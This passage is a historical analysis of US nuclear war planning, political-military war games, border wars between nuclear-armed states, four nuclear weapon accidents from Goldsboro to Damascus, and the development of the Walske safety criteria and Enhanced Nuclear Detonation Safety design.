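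By 1960 the Air Force and the Navy had drawn up separate plans that sent weapons to many of the same targets, and the Navy was about to add missile submarines. To coordinate the strikes, planners combined everything that year into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, describes the first version as essentially a massive nuclear strike. Its targets included military sites and cities.

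The coordinated plan was still unrestrained. According to the National Security Archive, it would have hit a Russian city the size of Nagasaki with three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had more than eleven times the power of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, called the fallout it would produce "fantastic".

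By then Soviet missiles had begun to threaten American cities, and a crisis over Berlin made the old threat less credible, because few people could believe that a president would risk New York over a blocked road to Berlin. The Kennedy administration turned to flexible response, which the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* defines as an initial response short of nuclear weapons. When Pentagon officials drafted the policy in May 1961, the White House wanted them to consider raising the threshold for nuclear use still further. NATO adopted its own version in 1967. The alliance would first defend itself directly, then escalate deliberately, and launch a general nuclear attack only if both had failed.

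The war plan changed much less than the speeches did. McNamara's first revision remained massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) shows that a military review in June 1964 still required 95 percent damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets and an option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. Planners left fire out of their damage estimates, so the real destruction would probably have been greater.

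Budgets, rivalry between the services, new Soviet weapons and a crisis prompted these changes. Some of them were sensible, but nobody had seen massive retaliation fail in a nuclear war or could observe whether flexible response would do better. The belief that a nuclear war could be fought in controlled steps was especially hard to check, because it concerned what two frightened governments would do to each other.

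### War games

Games were a way to put people in that position. In a political-military game, teams act as governments in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Umpires rule on what happens next and what each team learns about it. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described the games that RAND played in the 1950s. They valued the games for education, for trying out a strategy before a real crisis, and for finding questions that need research. They did not list predicting the course of a war among the uses.

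In several war games of the mid-1950s, some played at the highest levels, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but never prevented it from striking back. Senior officials took this as confirmation that deterrence was working. RAND found that the designers had assumed in advance how much warning there would be. A real enemy would try to fly over, under or around the radar, but the simulated one often flew into the defences to give the defenders practice. The games had therefore reassured officials about a weakness that the base study had exposed.

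Proud Prophet, the most famous American game, gave its players more freedom. Schelling suggested the idea to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger in 1981, and several hundred people took part in the summer of 1983. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, reconstructs the play. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, secretly made the main American decisions while stand-ins took their places. An American "red" team played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling led the umpires.

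The game opened with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, followed by a Soviet invasion. When NATO's front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The red team responded with similar weapons. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, and later strategic weapons against military bases, some close to cities. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

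The American side had followed NATO doctrine at each stage. Its planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but the red team never accepted one. According to the official account of the game, signals that one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand. Weinberger and Vessey reportedly rejected several existing ideas afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack.

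The Pentagon has released its report on the game only with heavy deletions, so accounts of it depend mainly on participants' recollections. Americans also made the "Soviet" decisions, so the game could not establish how Moscow would have reacted to a limited strike. It did show that informed people, given the Soviet plans as Washington understood them, saw no reason to stop where NATO expected them to, which was enough to make the doctrine look unsafe.

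A single game also shows only one way events could unfold. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a game that researchers could record, change in one respect and run again, much like an experiment. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes a more recent series of fifteen games about a war between the United States and China, run to find out what makes nuclear use more likely. Three ended in general nuclear war, and the researchers concluded that American diplomacy mattered much more than nuclear brinkmanship.

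Three in fifteen is 20 percent, but even if the runs were independent trials of a single process, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. That rate still wouldn't be the chance of nuclear war in a real conflict, because the designers chose the scenario and left out ethics and wider politics, and the players had better information than leaders would have with their communications failing. Comparing runs can suggest which conditions make escalation more likely, but not how a president behaves when the deaths are real. Players might escalate too readily because nothing is at stake, or they might be calmer than a leader who has just lost a city, and no one knows which error is larger. Leaders have faced stakes like these only in rare crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

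### Fighting between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states have some experience of fighting each other on a small scale. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of men died in the battles there. Clashes continued until August, while Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. The two heads of government met in September, and border talks followed.

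In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India's government ordered its air force not to cross the line. Hundreds of soldiers died on each side before Pakistan withdrew in July, under American pressure.

The fighting in May 2025 was shorter but spread much farther. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles, and India hit several air bases, including one beside Pakistan's military headquarters in Rawalpindi. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

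People who think deterrence works can point out that the armies in all three conflicts did far less than they could have. Governments limited their targets or the area of fighting, and they stopped within days or months. Nuclear weapons did not prevent these conflicts from starting, but on this view they gave both sides a strong reason to keep the fighting small. Some political scientists add that the weapons may make small wars easier to start, since each side trusts the other to avoid a large one.

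The details fit the theory less neatly. In 1969 China had a small arsenal that the Soviet Union might well have destroyed in a first strike. By the base study's logic, China's weapons should have deterred very little and might have invited an attack, but the Soviet Union did not attack. Perhaps even a slight chance of losing one city deterred Soviet leaders, or perhaps they were more worried about an endless conventional war against a country of 800 million people. In 1999 India had a diplomatic reason to stay on its own side of the line, because foreign governments were blaming Pakistan. Nuclear fear and these other motives would all lead to restraint, so we can't tell from the restraint which of them caused it.

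There are also very few cases. By the same 95 percent calculation as for weapon accidents, three conflicts without nuclear use are consistent with a risk of nuclear war as high as 63 percent in each. Adding the air strikes that India and Pakistan exchanged in 2019 lowers that limit only to 53 percent. The true risk is probably far smaller, but that judgment rests mainly on beliefs about how leaders behave, and the number of conflicts adds little support for it.

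India has also used its air force more aggressively against Pakistan over time. It kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and struck air bases across the country in 2025. After each round, Indian officials could reasonably infer that the last step had been safe and that a slightly larger one might be too. India is thus learning by trial and error how much force Pakistan will tolerate before using nuclear weapons, and it could be certain of that limit only after exceeding it.

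## Four weapon accidents and what each changed

Unlike border wars, accidents with nuclear weapons left wreckage that investigators could examine. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 American accidents that burned a weapon, set off its high explosive or spread radioactive material. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion. Four accidents between 1961 and 1980 usually get much of the credit for making American weapons safer. All four involved sealed-pit weapons, whose cores were already in place.

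### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The plane was on airborne alert, the Air Force's practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Five of the eight crew members survived. Two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out as the plane broke up. One bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart on impact. Searchers dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland but could not find a piece of the bomb that contained uranium, so the Air Force bought the right to control digging there.

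The other bomb went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and landed almost intact under its parachute. Some of its safeguards depended on whether the bomb was falling, which happens in a crash as well as in an attack. According to Sandia reports described by the National Security Archive (2022), the breakup pulled the lanyards connecting the bomb to the aircraft, as a deliberate release would have. The opening parachute then started other devices, including a battery.

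The sequence stopped at the ready/safe switch, which was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in 1969. According to Weaver, Jones found that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms.

Suppose that each of four safeguards has a 1 percent chance of failing in an accident. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 100 million accidents, on average. But if the fall defeats three of them, only the fourth is left, and the chance that all four fail is 1 percent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards they had counted as independent.

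The switch that held was not especially reliable. In many weapons of the time, a small motor turned the switch when it received a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, so a short circuit could also turn it. This happened in 1962, when four hydrogen bombs unloaded from an aircraft on alert duty turned out to have their switches in the armed position. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that one of his engineers spent seven months tracing the fault to a loose nut, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line.

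That episode did not meet the Pentagon's definition of an accident, but it showed how the last safeguard at Goldsboro might have failed. Donnell's slides report 25 ready/safe switches that operated by mistake between 1961 and 1981. The failure rate can't be calculated without the number of switches in service, but the count shows that a bomb could have fallen from a plane with its switch in the wrong position.

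A Sandia engineer went to Goldsboro with the Air Force's response team and wrote one of the reports on the bombs. Sandia had already designed a modification to make this type of bomb respond better to such an accident, and the Air Force was due to install it. After the crash, officials withdrew all bombs of that type from deployment and stored them until crews had modified them. The accident therefore sped up a repair that engineers already knew was needed. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that crews made such repairs on time.

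He also thought that for years afterwards weapon designers failed to appreciate the danger from accidents. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of all five weapons burned. Stevens does not recall Sandia's weapon developers being particularly concerned about how their hardware had behaved in the fire.

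### Palomares, 1966

In January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert collided with the tanker refuelling it, and both crashed near Palomares on the Spanish coast. Seven of the eleven crew members died. The bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell separately. The high explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. Searchers found a third bomb on land and recovered the fourth from the sea on 7 April. Workers removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation and shipped it to the United States, while Spanish officials monitored the clean-up.

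Nothing in the bombs kept their high explosive from going off on impact, but the design of the explosive and the core worked as a safeguard against a nuclear explosion. An explosion that starts at one point compresses the core unevenly, and designers tried to ensure that it would produce almost no nuclear yield, a property they called one-point safety.

The Air Force sent a team that included a Sandia safety specialist, two people from Los Alamos and one from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons laboratories. The team concentrated on clearing up and finding the missing bomb. Sandia engineers calculated how the bomb would have fallen and predicted a point within a few hundred feet of where the Navy eventually found it.

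Scientists already had better data on scattered plutonium than Palomares could provide, because nobody had instruments in place there when the bombs landed. In 1963 American and British teams had deliberately dispersed plutonium at a Nevada test range, with instruments on the ground and hanging from balloons. Stevens wrote decades later that these trials still provided the only definitive measurements of how much plutonium such an accident releases into the air.

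The Air Force's scientific advisers set up a committee under Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. It met twice, in 1966 and in February 1967. It mainly proposed mechanical safing, a physical device in the explosive and nuclear assembly that would further reduce the chance of a nuclear yield in an accident. The committee wanted such a device, if feasible, in all existing bombs, all future bombs and warheads, and any older warhead due to leave the continental United States. By December 1966 a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had proposed a design.

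Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Teller in March 1967 to urge caution. He objected that the Livermore proposal would combine two functions that Sandia kept separate, preventing accidents and preventing unauthorized use. One device could not do both, because they require unblocking the circuit at different times. A control device should unblock it as soon as a proper order arrives, so that the crew is ready to act, but a safety switch should keep it blocked for as long as practicable, until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target.

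The committee later made more modest proposals, asking for better instruments to find plutonium on the ground and for locators to help searchers find crashed aircraft and sunken weapons. The Air Force's own instrument apparently never appeared, but the Atomic Energy Commission paid Livermore to develop one that became the national standard. Crash locators went into military transport aircraft.

### Thule, 1968

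On 21 January 1968 another B-52 on airborne alert crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway at Thule, an American base in Greenland. The impact and fire destroyed all four of its bombs, and their high explosive detonated and spread plutonium over the ice. As at Palomares, there was no nuclear yield, but the bombs had nothing to keep the explosive from detonating in a crash.

The Air Force sent a team from the same New Mexico base as before. A Sandia specialist who knew the bombs well spent weeks on the ice helping to find and identify fragments. Engineers could learn less from the fragments than from the Goldsboro bomb, which had landed intact enough for them to trace its arming sequence step by step. Other scientists negotiated with Denmark's nuclear commission over how clean the ice had to be. The recovery took four months, and crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated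 ice, snow, water and wreckage.

The government permanently cancelled airborne alert the day after the crash, according to Weaver. After Palomares and Thule, the Pentagon also decided to look for ways to make weapons less likely to scatter plutonium and to set numerical limits on the risk of an unintended detonation, according to Donnell.

Work on those limits, the Walske criteria, began before the Thule crash. The Pentagon official Carl Walske had been discussing new wording with Sandia's engineers since 1967, partly because he worried about how the public might read the old requirement. The criteria came out less than two months after the crash, which may have sped up the work.

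Scattered plutonium proved harder to deal with. In 1968 Sandia and Los Alamos began Project Crescent, a design study for a bomb whose high explosive would not detonate in a crash or fire. They tried putting the critical parts inside a very strong, insulated case. Scale models and calculations showed that the bomb would have to be several inches wider and heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not accept. The project's electrical work was more useful. It produced a switch that responded only to a particular train of pulses, so ordinary current from a damaged aircraft would not operate it.

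### Damascus, 1980

On the evening of 18 September 1980 two airmen arrived at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, for what The Mobility Forum's *AMC Heritage* (2020) describes as a routine pressure check. The missile burned liquid fuel and carried a 9-megaton warhead. Hartsell (2006) says in a local newspaper article, *Titan missile crisis*, that the work came at the end of a 16-hour day. At about 6:30 an airman dropped a wrench socket weighing nearly nine pounds. It fell 70 or 80 feet, bounced, and pierced the fuel tank of the missile's first stage.

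According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, the Air Force had evacuated the silo's crew by 9 p.m., and an hour later its police began moving residents out of nearby houses. Early the next morning two men, Senior Airman David Livingston and Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, went in to measure the fuel vapour and got maximum readings. They returned to the surface to wait for orders, and at about 3 a.m. the missile exploded. Livingston died that day, and 21 other people were injured in the explosion or the rescue.

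Published accounts disagree about some details. The encyclopedia says the 740-ton silo door landed about 600 feet from the complex, while Hartsell says it landed a quarter of a mile away, more than twice as far. The warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate. Its safety features worked, and no radioactive material escaped.

The safeguards that failed were those of the missile and the people looking after it. No barrier kept a falling tool away from the fuel tank, and in more than eight hours nobody found a way to make the leaking fuel safe. In January 1978, oxidizer, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had leaked from the same silo and drifted across a highway in a cloud 3,000 feet long. The Air Force quickly repaired that leak, but the repair did not protect the fuel tank from a dropped socket.

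A congressional inquiry found the Titan II programme essentially reliable. It recommended better communication between the Air Force and local officials, and a change to the Air Force's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a nuclear weapon was at an accident site. In February 1981, Aviation Week (1981) reported that a panel had judged the missile "safe and supportable". Neither finding supported retiring the missile, but the Air Force withdrew its Titan IIs between 1982 and 1987.

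### Which changes would have happened anyway

| Type of change | What changed, and how soon | Would it have happened without the accidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert posture | Fewer airborne alert flights after Palomares, none after Thule | Probably, but later |
| Warhead design | A waiting repair made soon after Goldsboro, new safety switches over many years | The repair would have, and the new switches perhaps more slowly |
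| Emergency response | New plutonium detectors and crash locators after Palomares, advice on informing local officials after Damascus | Less likely |
| Missile retirement | Titan II withdrawn two to seven years after Damascus | Very probably |

Airborne alert was already losing support when the Thule bomber crashed. The flights were expensive, and missiles in silos and submarines had taken over the most urgent targets. Stevens reports that officials cut back the flights after Palomares, "supposedly" for these reasons. The accidents probably ended the flights some years sooner. Keeping the bombers on the ground reduced the danger at once and didn't require redesigning any weapons.

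Warhead design is the hardest case to judge. A Sandia report from October 1961 set out several principles that later weapons used, such as keeping energy sources away from the detonators and making components fail in a safe position. The report appeared nine months after Goldsboro, but Stevens attributes it mainly to the rapid deployment of weapons overseas. Stevens worked at Sandia, and censors removed much of his section on Goldsboro, so his account may give the engineers' foresight too much credit.

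The Bunker Hill fire shows that an accident could happen without anyone at the Sandia laboratory learning much from it. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer there, complained in a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more people worked on reliability than on safety. Managers recalled the copies and kept one on file. Howard, who had been the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons during the Palomares recovery, then returned to Sandia and became a vice president. In February 1968, a month after Thule, he called a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believed was the laboratory's first, and invited Brumleve. A new safety department followed that summer.

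Palomares and Thule probably mattered because they gave people who already wanted safer weapons an audience and a budget. Those people's work led to Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), the design method that American warheads still use. ENDS was slow to reach the weapons. In 1974, thirteen years after Goldsboro, Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified because of safety problems. According to the National Security Archive, officials mostly delayed acting.

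The accidents improved emergency response more than any other part of weapon safety. Teams learned how to look for a bomb on the seabed and how to agree on a cleanup standard with a foreign government, neither of which they could easily have practised in advance. They also learned to slow down. After an accident near Cumberland, Maryland, in 1964, a Sandia engineer objected that people were about to disturb the bombs without knowing what condition they were in, which led to a more careful procedure. In December that year, a warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of a missile silo in South Dakota. Sandia warned in its accident report that removing the warhead improperly could have had "serious consequences".

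The Air Force would almost certainly have retired the Titan II even without the Damascus accident. The missile had entered service in 1962, and the Air Force already had solid-fuelled missiles, which did not require work on tanks of liquid fuel. The accident may have made it harder to justify keeping an old missile. Rebuilding the destroyed complex would have cost an estimated $225 million, so the Air Force filled it with soil, gravel and broken concrete. Retiring the Titan II did not end fires in silos. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman III silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and found that a fire had burned through cables to the missile five days earlier without anyone noticing.

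### The claim about command and control

The main changes to command and control, the system through which leaders order a nuclear attack or prevent one, had origins other than these accidents, though people sometimes credit the accidents with them. Permissive action links (PALs), coded devices that block arming without authorization, came from worries that someone might seize or misuse American weapons stationed in allied countries. Those worries had little to do with the bomber crash in North Carolina. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons assigned to NATO.

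Changes to the warning system followed false alarms. In June 1980, three months before Damascus, American warning centres twice received false reports of a missile attack. No weapon was damaged in either incident. The Senate's armed services chairman asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* concentrated on those two incidents.

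The best evidence for the claim is Sandia's report of October 1961, which dealt with accidents and also recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. Goldsboro may well have made the report's readers more attentive. But the accidents changed where the weapons were and how they behaved in a crash, and left the chain of command much as it was. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because PALs and safety switches block the same arming circuits.

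### What the accidents could show about detonation and war

Contamination accidents are useful evidence about unintended nuclear detonation because they involve some of the same steps. A warhead might detonate if stray electricity got through the arming circuits and fired its detonators, or if a blow or a fire set off its conventional explosive at a point where the design failed to prevent a nuclear yield. Goldsboro showed engineers how close a crash could bring a bomb to detonating electrically. They also learned from the accidents of the 1960s that fire, crushing and stray current could occur in the same accident, and that they should assume these would happen in the worst possible order.

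The crashes at Palomares and Thule tested the other route, but too few times to settle much. The high explosive went off in at most six bombs, and none produced a nuclear yield. By the same 95 percent calculation, six explosions without a nuclear yield are consistent with a risk as high as 39 percent per explosion.

Calculations and deliberate tests revealed a danger that those six explosions had not. In 1967 and 1968 weapon scientists realised that an explosion starting at one particular point could have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Most people had understood the requirement to be one in a million. One could still reach that figure by assuming that only one accident in a thousand would start the explosion there, because the two chances multiply to one in a million. Stevens considered this a good example of how multiplying probabilities can hide errors in each of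 them. In April 1968 the Pentagon tightened the rule so that the one-in-a-million limit applied wherever the explosion began.

A nuclear war would depend on what leaders believed and decided, and investigators could learn almost nothing about that from the four accidents. None of them caused a nuclear explosion that a government might have mistaken for an attack, and none happened while the superpowers were close to war. Officials could have understood exactly why the Goldsboro bomb failed to explode and still not known how Moscow or Washington would have reacted if it had.

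Before airborne alert ended, for example, officials could see from the crashes that the flights were dangerous. But the flights also kept some bombers safe from a surprise attack, which gave the Soviet Union less reason to try one. The crashes provided no evidence about how much that protection mattered. To judge whether the country could do without it, officials had to estimate how many missiles would survive a Soviet attack and whether that number would be enough to deter Soviet leaders.

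## Warhead safety design and the one-in-a-million standard

Ending airborne alert took armed bombers out of the sky, but thousands of sealed-pit weapons remained on runways, in trucks and in silos, where a fire or crash could still damage them. To judge whether those weapons were safe enough, officials had to decide what chance of an unintended detonation they would accept and how to tell whether a weapon met that limit.

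### The first attempts to set an acceptable risk

In the 1950s, analysts first considered how much risk the public might tolerate. In the Defense Department study that compared bomb accidents with natural disasters, they treated one accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in 100,000 years as acceptable. A second study estimated the actual risk. According to Weaver, who takes the figures from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, it put the chance of any one weapon exploding in storage at one in 10 million over the weapon's lifetime. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, the estimated chance of an explosion in any decade was one in five for hydrogen bombs and 100 percent for atomic bombs.

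A one-in-five chance per decade is about one in fifty per year, roughly 2,000 times the limit proposed in the first study. The second study overestimated the risk, at least for atomic bombs, since decades passed without an accidental explosion. But sealed-pit weapons were new, and nobody had much evidence of how they would behave in a crash, so analysts could defend a wide range of figures.

A decade later, officials still disagreed about what such figures meant. Some agencies calculated the chance that a weapon would explode once an accident had happened. Others multiplied that by the chance of the accident, which made the same weapon look much safer. A stated probability might apply to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or to a lifetime. The requirement for the W66, a warhead for an antimissile missile, was one in a million, with no unit specified.

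Walske, the Pentagon official who took up the problem in 1967, worked out how a critic might read that. If the figure meant one in a million per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, then:

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

Stevens recalls that a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was politically unacceptable to anyone in authority. The one-in-a-million figure was a different claim, because Sandia's designers had meant it as the chance for each weapon in each accident.

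### The Walske criteria

Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set separate limits for normal conditions and for accidents, and in April he added one for one-point safety. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a review by the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reproduces three of the limits. Stevens gives a fourth, for a warhead in flight.

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability |
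|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environment, before launch | 1 in a million per weapon, per accident or exposure |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| High explosive set off at any one point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The first three limits apply to a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components in a weapon that has received only specified signals, such as those used for monitoring. For a bomb, "before launch" means before it receives its first arming signal. A normal environment is one the military expects and in which the weapon must stay fully reliable. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire, the weapon may stop working but must still be safe. The limits do not cover a person who deliberately sends the correct signals.

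At the limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime, 10,000 weapons would together carry a risk of one in 100,000 under normal conditions, which the people consulted thought was probably acceptable. Accidents would add to that risk. If 300 weapons were in accidents while the stockpile existed, and each only just met the one-in-a-million limit, they would add a risk of 3 in 10,000. That is thirty times the risk from normal conditions, so the total depends mostly on how many accidents happen.

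Walske and the engineers chose these numbers by discussing what would be tolerable, not from measurements. Drell's panel later wrote that there was "nothing magic" about one in a million. Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that, as he understood it, the new standards would not increase development time or costs. He had consulted people at the laboratories, so the engineers may not yet have realised how far their weapons were from meeting the standards.

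### Testing for one-point safety

The one-point limit was the easiest to test, because scientists could deliberately set off a weapon's explosive and measure what happened. At Los Alamos, they used tests and calculations to study detonations that began on the explosive's outer surface, where a flying fragment or a fire would be likely to start one. But each test covered only one device and one starting point. By the rule of three, it would take about three million detonations without a nuclear yield to demonstrate a risk as low as one in a million. So they had to estimate the probability mainly by calculation and use tests as a check.

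Weapon scientists had learned in 1967 and 1968, from the one unusually dangerous starting point, that their calculations had gaps. In the late 1980s they found that their computer models had also been too simple. For most of the Cold War, computers could model an explosion in only two dimensions. Faster machines now allowed scientists to calculate in three, and the House Armed Services Committee report describes some of the older results as misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended detonation was greater than previously believed.

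Walske's rule also required one-point safety to be inherent in the nuclear design. Designers could not meet it by adding a device that blocked the nuclear reaction until someone removed it, since a crew might remove the device too early. A similar problem arose in 1967, before a nuclear explosion meant to release natural gas in New Mexico. The explosive was not one-point safe, and the Livermore laboratory planned to remove its mechanical protection before lowering it down the hole. Bob Reed, a Sandia engineer on the safety group, objected, and the organisers postponed the test until they could remove the protection underground.

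### What fire did to the electronics

Stevens became head of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968. He remembers agreeing with his superiors that his small team would have about two years to find a way to make weapons orders of magnitude safer, and would otherwise go back to ordinary development work.

He already distrusted the usual methods. Sandia had concluded that too few weapons had been through accidents to support a meaningful probability. To get around this, contractors calculated how each part might fail and combined the results. Some arrived at overall risks as low as one in 100 billion, though no record of accidents could have supplied the inputs for such a figure.

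To see how hard the calculation was, Stevens's team gave a computer program the wiring diagram of an imaginary electric stove. The stove was unclassified, but its switches worked much like those in an early nuclear weapon. Even for the stove, Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far too many ways to fail for anyone to examine them all. Stevens and his counterpart at Sandia's Livermore branch agreed to stop attaching probabilities to nuclear safety analyses.

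Between 1969 and 1972 the team worked with Sandia's materials specialists to find out what parts do when they burn. They started with bare materials, such as the plastic coating on copper wire, then tested circuit boards sealed in protective plastic. They hoped to write a handbook that designers could use to predict how each material would respond, but the tests showed that this was impossible. Plastic insulates when it is cool, but it chars as it burns, and the char can conduct electricity. Every sealing plastic they tested could be expected, over a certain range of temperatures and heating times, to cause short circuits between wires that the designer had kept apart.

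Older safety analyses had assumed nearly the opposite. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that engineers had expected fire to melt soldered joints and break the circuits. They had also assumed that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud, when it might only spread the damage. According to Weaver, crushing was just as unpredictable because it could push together wires from opposite sides of a warhead or force a switch closed.

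One of the test boards came from the W72, a warhead Sandia had just finished developing for the Walleye glide bomb. A strong current charred the plastic and spattered metal across the board, which created new connections between circuits. Sandia had production stopped, recalled the five or so finished units, and then added fuses to prevent such currents.

The team put its burned and crushed hardware on display, along with parts from real accidents, and Stan Spray, who led the design work, talked visitors through it. By 1990 about 5,000 people had attended what became known as the "burned board" briefing. Stevens wanted arguments like this, where an engineer puts the parts on a table, states how they will behave and invites sceptics to prove him wrong. Sceptics can check a claim about how parts behave much more easily than a claimed probability of one in 100 billion.

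The standard also helped engineers find particular faults. In 1972 an Army safety committee, advised by Sandia, ruled that the electronics the Army had designed for its Safeguard antimissile system did not adequately prevent a detonation in an accident. The project office appealed to Walske with a slide showing a looser limit than one in a million. Its briefer explained that the stricter figure applied only to the warhead. Walske objected and asked whether the Army could support even the looser figure. Nobody from the Army answered. Stevens told him that hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident.

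A special study followed. Jack Hickman of Sandia found that a short circuit from a large generator could burn open a normally closed safety switch and fire the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. Engineers corrected the fault but could not fix some other problems in time, so the Army agreed to leave each warhead disconnected until a crew was about to lower the missile into its silo.

### How ENDS works

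Spray's group began asking whether a few parts of a weapon would behave in a fire as engineers had predicted, instead of how the entire weapon would behave. By mid-1969 the group had the basic idea of what became Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). An ENDS warhead does not have to survive an accident intact, as long as its safety-critical parts either keep working or fail in a known order.

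The first principle is isolation. Designers put the parts needed for detonation, such as the detonators and the circuits that fire them, inside a sealed "exclusion region". Metal barriers around it keep out stray electricity, including lightning. A barrier with no openings would also stop the crew from firing the weapon, so designers leave small openings and close each with a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that passes energy only after receiving the right signal.

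The next principle is incompatibility, which means that nothing in an accident should resemble that signal. Many wires in an aircraft carry the 28 volts that turned the old motorised switches, so a strong link instead needs a "unique signal", often a sequence of 24 steps, each driven by one of two small motors or electromagnets. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so random pulses would have about a one in 16.8 million chance of producing the right one in a single attempt.

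Pulses in a real accident are not random. A damaged generator, for example, might repeat the same pulse many times, so engineers also avoid sequences that electrical equipment is likely to produce. Most strong links allow only one attempt and lock after a wrong step. The weapon does not store the sequence, which arrives only when a crew deliberately arms the weapon.

ENDS weapons normally have two strong links. One opens in response to a code from the operator, and the other opens after sensors detect motion that matches the weapon's intended flight. Goldsboro showed why a weapon needs both, because a crash can reproduce the motion but is very unlikely to produce the code.

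A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier or strong link, so ENDS also relies on inoperability. Designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. This is often a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators and contains material that melts at a fairly low temperature. Once the capacitor melts, it no longer matters if the strong links fail. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to putting an ice cream bar and a steel padlock in the same fire.

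The weak link can be counted on to fail before the strong link in a fire only if both get equally hot. In the first generation of ENDS weapons, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always close to the strong links, and Plummer and Greenwood admit that a local hot spot could damage a strong link first. Engineers also worried about accidents that tore the firing circuits away from the explosive and exposed the detonator cables, because stray current could then bypass the strong link. Livermore addressed this with a strong link that keeps a small explosive pellet, which also served as the weak link, out of line between the detonator and the main charge.

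### Multiplying the safeguards

The last principle, independence, lets engineers combine the failure rates of a weapon's parts to support a claim of one in a million. They could hardly test a single switch to that standard. Wolfgang estimates that they would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves would use, and the rule of three gives a figure of three million. Showing that a switch fails no more than once in a thousand takes about 3,000 successful tests. That is still a lot, especially if each kind of accident needs its own tests, but physical analysis can supply some of the evidence.

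If an accident defeats each of two strong links with a probability of one in a thousand, and the failures are independent, then:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Three such safeguards would lower the chance to one in a billion, the limit for normal conditions. In a simplified example, Wolfgang assumes that an accident destroys one of a warhead's three switches. The other two still meet the limit for accidents.

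Everything depends on the word "independent". Suppose that each of the two strong links still fails once in a thousand accidents, but 1 percent of those failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a blow that crushes them together or a mistake in manufacturing. The chance of losing both is then:

separate causes: (0.99 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 0.98 in a million

shared cause: 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 10 in a million

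total: about 11 in a million

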